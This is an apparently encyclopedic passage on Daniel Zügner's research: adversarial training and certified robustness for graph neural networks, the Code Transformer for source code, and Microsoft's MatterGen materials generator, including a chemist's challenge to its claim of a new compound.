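Adversarial training means attacking the model at every step of training and teaching it to classify the altered data correctly. It is one of the few defences that have lasted for image classifiers. The evidence for it was weaker on graphs, and Zügner and Günnemann found in their 2020 paper that it did not seem to improve provable robustness.

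Three years later, Zügner co-authored *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023), which reached a more favourable conclusion. The paper argued that earlier studies had used an unsuitable learning setting and models that were too rigid.

In the usual setting, where the test nodes are already in the graph during training, a defender could store the clean graph, ignore any later attack, and be perfectly robust without learning anything useful. Gosch and colleagues found a similar problem in earlier studies, which had trained a model on the clean graph and then used its predictions as labels for the test nodes. Most of the reported gain in robustness came from those labels, and adversarial training on its own sometimes made a GCN less robust. The researchers therefore kept the test nodes out of the graph during training.

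A GCN also has little room to adapt, because its way of averaging neighbours is fixed. Gosch and colleagues used GPRGNN, a model that learns how much weight to give to nodes at each distance:

Z = softmax(Σ γ_k Â^k H).

Here H holds scores calculated from each node's own attributes, and the model learns the coefficients γ_k for distances from 0 to 10. If false links make distant nodes unreliable, training can reduce the coefficients for larger distances.

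They also limited the changes at each node. Without such a limit, a budget of 5% of the links in Cora-ML allows 798 changes, enough to replace the whole neighbourhood of many nodes. When they trained GPRGNN against attacks without this limit on a small social network, it learned to almost ignore the graph. In most of their experiments, they let the attacker change at most half of each node's links.

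The table gives their results on Citeseer. The attack in the third column changes 25% of the links and is tailored to each model. The last column shows the share of nodes whose prediction was both correct and certified against three added links.

| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, standard training | 72.0% | 45.3% | 1.7% |
| GCN, adversarial training | 71.8% | 56.2% | 12.4% |
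| Soft Median | 72.9% | 61.5% | 62.0% |
| GPRGNN, standard training | 74.2% | 50.8% | 44.1% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 73.7% | 70.1% | 69.1% |

The certificates in the last column come from randomised smoothing, which classifies 100,000 randomly altered copies of the graph, takes a majority vote, and calculates how many changed links the vote can withstand. The guarantee is statistical and applies to the vote, not to a single run of the model. Günnemann's survey of the field calls such certificates model-agnostic because they work for any classifier, whereas Zügner's depend on the structure of the GCN.

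These results fit the explanation that the GCN was too rigid. Adversarial training raised the GCN's accuracy under attack by 11 percentage points, but its certified accuracy remained low. The results do not directly overturn the 2020 finding, which concerned a different certificate. GPRGNN also had much of its certified accuracy before any adversarial training.

The limit on changes, or budget, also matters. A node with one link has a budget of zero, and one with two or three links has a budget of one. Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three links. Nettack's budget was far larger, so GPRGNN's high accuracy under attack in 2023 does not mean that it would remain accurate under an attack on that scale.

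### Testing defences with tailored attacks

Researchers often test a defence with attacks planned on an ordinary GCN, but these may miss the defended model's weaknesses. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (NeurIPS 2022), Felix Mujkanovic, Geisler, Günnemann and Bojchevski tailored attacks to each of seven popular defences and found that most of the defences were barely more robust than an undefended model. They recommended tailored attacks as the standard test and released their altered graphs so that others could make a quick first check of new defences.

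Soft Median did better than that in the 2023 comparison. Under attacks tailored to it, its accuracy on Citeseer was 16 percentage points higher than an ordinary GCN's. But Geisler and Zügner co-wrote both the paper that introduced Soft Median and the comparison, so this was not an independent test.

### Recognition in 2023

The 2018 attack paper received a 2023 Frontiers of Science Award in big data technology. The International Congress for Basic Science (ICBS) gives these awards for influential work from the previous five years, according to its *Frontiers of Science Awards* (2023). The congress timetable for 20 July 2023 included a 45-minute talk about certificates for attributes and links and about robust training, with the same title as Zügner's thesis. Zügner may have given it as an award lecture, but the timetable left the speaker's name blank and did not mention the award.

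## Source code, the move to Microsoft Research and MatterGen

While still in Munich, Zügner applied graph methods to computer programs. A program is a sequence of tokens (words and symbols), but it also has a syntax tree, which records how its parts nest inside one another. A function's name and the variable it returns may be far apart in the text but only five steps apart in the tree. In *Language-Agnostic Representation Learning of Source Code from Structure and Context*, Zügner, Kirschstein and colleagues (2021) presented the Code Transformer, a model that uses both the token sequence and the tree.

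A Transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, calculates an attention score for every pair of tokens. The score determines how much token i draws on token j. In the Code Transformer it is

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j + Σ q_i · W_s φ(r_s) + bias terms.

Here q_i and k_j are lists of numbers calculated from the two tokens, so their product measures how well the tokens' contents match. The sum runs over five distances r_s between the tokens. The function φ turns each distance into a list of numbers, and the trainable matrix W_s controls that distance's effect on attention. One distance is measured along the text. The other four come from the tree: the number of steps between the tokens, the number of levels between them, their separation among siblings, and personalised PageRank.

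The researchers tested the model on code summarisation, here predicting a function's name from its body. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which rise with correct parts of a name and fall with missing or wrong ones. GREAT is an earlier Transformer that uses only direct links in the tree.

| Language | GREAT | Code Transformer, trained on one language | Code Transformer, trained on four |
|---|---|---|---|
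| Python | 33.2 | 35.0 | 36.2 |
| JavaScript | 28.9 | 32.1 | 33.1 |
| Ruby | 23.4 | 27.5 | 31.2 |
| Go | 48.2 | 51.3 | 53.1 |

GREAT normally uses language-specific information as well, but the software for extracting it was not public, so GREAT was not tested at its best. Training on all four languages together helped most with Ruby, which had the fewest examples. Without the tree, joint training raised the Ruby score by only 1.7 points and slightly lowered the Python score.

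### Joining Microsoft Research

Microsoft Research (2022) created the web page for its AI for Science lab in July 2022, two months after Zügner finished his doctorate. He joined the lab's materials team, and Microsoft Research's *Materials* page still listed him as a senior researcher in July 2026. In 2023 he co-authored a paper, led by Marloes Arts, in which the team trained a diffusion model on simplified protein structures and used it to supply the forces for simulating how proteins move.

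His best-known work at Microsoft is MatterGen. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues first described it in the preprint *MatterGen* (2023) and published the final version in *Nature* as *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025).

The *Nature* paper has 26 authors, and Zügner is one of seven who contributed equally. According to the contribution statement, these seven conceived the study, implemented the methods, ran computational experiments and wrote the paper. Two of them, Ryota Tomioka and Tian Xie, led the research. The statement does not separate Zügner's work from that of the other six. He is listed third, but the order of the non-corresponding authors is random. All seven are inventors on a pending Microsoft patent application.

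### From noise to a crystal

Researchers often look for materials by screening, which means calculating the properties of many known or hypothetical compounds and keeping the best. The largest searches for unknown crystals have covered between one million and ten million candidates. The preprint put the number of potentially stable compounds of four elements alone at about ten billion. MatterGen takes the opposite approach, inverse design, in which the user specifies a property and the model proposes crystals that might have it.

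A crystal consists of a small block of atoms, the unit cell, repeated in every direction. MatterGen represents it as

M = (A, X, L),

where A lists the chemical element of each atom, X gives the atoms' positions and L is a 3 × 3 matrix describing the three edges of the cell. Positions are fractions of the edges, so (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) means 20% of the way along one edge, 30% along another and halfway along the last. The training set contained 607,683 structures with up to 20 atoms per cell.

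MatterGen is a diffusion model. During training, the program adds noise to real crystals and a neural network learns to remove it. To generate a new crystal, the program starts from noise and applies the network step by step. Zeni and colleagues designed a different kind of noise for each part of the crystal.

| Part | Effect of the noise | Result after many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Elements (A) | Hides the identity of more and more atoms | Every atom is a blank |
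| Positions (X) | Shifts the atoms at random | Atoms are equally likely to be anywhere in the cell |
| Lattice (L) | Changes the lengths and angles of the cell | A random cell, on average a cube of typical density |

Because the cell repeats, an atom that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one. If noise moves an atom at 0.95 forward by 0.10, its new position is 0.05.

For positions, a step of denoising has roughly the form

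x_(t−1) = x_t + (σ_t² − σ_(t−1)²) s(x_t) + fresh noise,

where σ_t is the amount of noise at step t and s is the score, which points towards more plausible structures. Suppose that only one crystal were possible, with the atom at x_0. Ignoring the wrap-around, the score would be (x_0 − x_t)/σ_t². If σ² then fell from 0.04 to 0.03, the step would move the atom a quarter of the way to x_0, apart from the fresh noise. With many possible crystals there is no single x_0, so the network has to estimate the score from the whole noisy structure.

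This network is a GNN with atoms as its nodes. If the input crystal is rotated, the scores for positions and lattice rotate with it, so the network does not have to learn from examples that a rotated crystal is the same material.

The choice of a cube of typical density matters. In their replies to referees, which *Nature* published in the *Peer Review File*, the researchers explained that standard noise would produce tiny cells, with atoms thousands of times closer together than in real crystals. When they tried standard noise for the lattice, the model failed to generate any crystals.

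### Steering the model towards a property

The base model generates plausible crystals but cannot target a chosen property. To make this possible, the researchers add small components called adapters to each layer of the network and continue training on crystals whose property values are known. The adapters have no effect on the output at first. This training changes all the network's weights, and the network learns to make predictions both with and without a target value. During generation, the program combines the two predictions to strengthen the target's influence.

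This two-stage approach suits materials science because calculating property values takes a lot of computation. The researchers had 605,000 structures with known magnetic density, but only 5,000 with a known bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists being squeezed from all sides.

### Checking stability

A generated crystal may be impossible to make, so the researchers checked samples with density functional theory (DFT), a standard method for approximating a material's energy from quantum mechanics. They first relaxed each crystal, moving its atoms to a nearby energy minimum. They then compared its energy with the convex hull, the lowest energy that the same atoms could reach as any combination of materials in a reference set. If a crystal has an energy of −1.95 eV per atom and the best combination has −2.00, the crystal is 0.05 eV per atom above the hull.

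Zeni and colleagues counted a crystal as stable if it was no more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. Of 1,024 generated structures, 75% met this standard, but only 3% were below the hull. One referee objected that the results depended heavily on the cut-off. The researchers replied that many materials that can be made lie slightly above the hull, and that only 8% of their training structures would meet the stricter standard.

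Later work with MatterGen supports the looser cut-off for at least one use. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) used the model to generate oxides of hafnium and zirconium, with a target of about 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. The form sought for its electrical behaviour is typically about 0.05 eV per atom less stable than the lowest-energy form, so a cut-off at zero would have excluded it.

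### What the experiments found

The main measure was the share of structures that were stable, unique (different from the model's other output) and new (absent from the reference data). Microsoft gives this share as 38.57% on its page for the model. The generated structures were also close to their relaxed forms. In 95% of cases, the average displacement was below 0.076 ångströms, about a seventh of the radius of a hydrogen atom.

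Several figures changed between the preprint and the *Nature* paper.

| Result | Preprint (2023) | *Nature* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the energy minimum, compared with earlier models | More than 15 times closer | More than 10 times closer |
| New structures | About 68% | 61% |
| Unique structures | 86% of 1 million | 52% of 10 million |
| Structures with a bulk modulus above 400 GPa | 277 from 500 DFT calculations | 106 from 180 |
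| Structures with magnetic density above 0.2 per cubic ångström | Up to 47 | Up to 18, from 180 DFT calculations |

During peer review, the researchers adopted a stricter definition of novelty and added a stronger competitor, DiffCSP, to their comparison. They found fewer very stiff structures mostly because they ran fewer calculations, since the success rate per calculation was similar (55% and 59%). Screening found only 40 such structures with the same 180 calculations, and the labelled training data contained two.

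Much of MatterGen's gain in new stable materials came from its larger training dataset, while the model's design mattered most for accuracy. Trained on the same small dataset as its competitors, MatterGen generated 60% more stable, unique and new structures. Training on the larger dataset added another 70%. But when the researchers also trained DiffCSP on the larger dataset, MatterGen's advantage on this measure was only 10%, according to the *Peer Review File*. MatterGen's structures were still more than five times closer to their relaxed forms than DiffCSP's. Preparing the larger dataset required more than 700,000 additional DFT calculations.

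The researchers also compared MatterGen with two established methods on 27 combinations of elements. Substitution swaps elements in known crystals, and random structure search tries random arrangements. MatterGen had the highest share of stable, unique and new structures throughout. But substitution was at least as good at finding the most stable structures made from three or four elements. With five elements, MatterGen did better, using 10,240 samples against about 70,000 for substitution and 600,000 for random search.

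In another experiment, the model generated candidates for two target properties at once, high magnetic density and a low supply-chain risk score. Cobalt and gadolinium, which are common in magnets with supply problems, almost disappeared from the results. A practical permanent magnet must meet requirements that the experiment did not target, such as keeping its magnetism at working temperatures. The model also generates too many crystals with little symmetry, especially when the cells are large.

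### Making a compound in the laboratory

The preprint reported no laboratory work, and one referee cited this among the reasons not to publish the paper in *Nature*. The Microsoft team then worked with a group led by Wenjie Li at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The researchers generated 8,192 candidates for each of four target values of bulk modulus, from 50 to 200 gigapascals (GPa). After filtering for novelty and stability, 75 candidates remained. Experts chose four to make, and one attempt succeeded, producing an oxide of tantalum and chromium that the researchers identified as TaCr2O6. Its target bulk modulus was 200 GPa, and DFT predicted 222 GPa.

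The team did not measure the bulk modulus directly. They pressed a tiny tip into the sample to find its Young's modulus E, which describes stiffness when a material is stretched or compressed in one direction, and then applied the standard formula

K = E / (3(1 − 2ν)).

The Poisson ratio ν describes how much a material narrows when stretched. Its value, 0.30, came from DFT, so K was E/1.2. Four measurements gave an average of 158 ± 11 GPa and a maximum of 169. The researchers preferred the maximum because the sample was probably porous, which would make it seem softer. The abstract's claim that the result was within 20% of the target depends on this choice, because 169 is about 16% below the target of 200 GPa, while 158 is 21% below.

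### Was the compound new?

The generated crystal had separate positions for tantalum and chromium atoms. In the real sample, the two elements occupied the same positions at random, which is called compositional disorder. Disorder makes it hard to judge whether a material is new, because a computer can generate many ordered versions of one disordered material and count each as a discovery.

A referee had raised this problem before publication. In response, the team wrote a program that checks whether an ordered crystal is a version of a known disordered one, and added 117,652 disordered structures to the reference data. Microsoft called the program "an initial solution" in its *MatterGen* announcement. It can only recognise materials in the reference data, so it missed Cr2MoO6, another of the four chosen compounds. A referee pointed out that this compound had already been made at high pressure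 in 1978.

Mikkel Juelsholt, a chemist at Humboldt University of Berlin, argues that the successful compound was not new either. Juelsholt presented the objection in a talk in November 2025 (Juelsholt, 2025) and published it in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026). Chemists first reported a tantalum-chromium oxide with the same disordered structure in 1971. That compound, TaCrO4, has equal amounts of the two metals, whereas TaCr2O6 has twice as much chromium as tantalum. Their crystal structures match when one is rotated by 90 degrees, though they look different at first sight.

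The disordered TaCrO4 was in the reference data used to check novelty, and three ordered versions were in the training data. Juelsholt accepts that nobody had reported the exact composition TaCr2O6. But tantalum and chromium can mix in this structure over a continuous range of proportions, so he regards TaCr2O6 as another member of a known series.

Juelsholt also reanalysed the team's X-ray data and concluded that they had not made TaCr2O6. Their analysis had assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible and can distort the estimated composition. When he allowed for realistic vibrations, he found that 43% of the metal atoms were tantalum, which is closer to the 50% in the old compound than to the 33% in the proposed one. He cautions that this figure may be wrong, because the team did not fully describe their instrument, and suggests measuring the sample again.

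He adds that the old compound has a bulk modulus of 181 GPa, higher than the 169 GPa measured for the supposedly new one, and that an accurate model should have proposed the old compound instead. This argument is weaker, because the team filtered out materials they recognised as known.

The objection seriously weakens MatterGen's only laboratory demonstration. It may also affect the 61% figure for new structures, which depends on the same program for recognising disorder. But Juelsholt looked through the other compounds the team had released and found no more that were already known, except some iron-based oxides that the team itself had described as probably disordered. He did not contact the team before publishing, and they do not appear to have replied publicly.

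### Public release and newer methods

Microsoft released MatterGen's code and training data under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. Neither the announcement nor the main text of the *Nature* paper discusses safety or misuse. Zügner gave a keynote on MatterGen at MultimodalAI'24, and his speaker biography for the event contains no statement about AI risk.

Other groups are working on the practical difficulties of generating materials. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed CrysVCD, a component that can be added to existing generators to make their proposals more likely to be stable and usable, as Winn (2026) reports in *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world*. MatInvent, from the Swiss university EPFL, generates materials with chosen properties using fewer computationally demanding calculations and less labelled data, according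 to Papageorgiou (2026) in *AI designs new materials with fewer calculations*. It is unclear whether either would outperform MatterGen on the same test.
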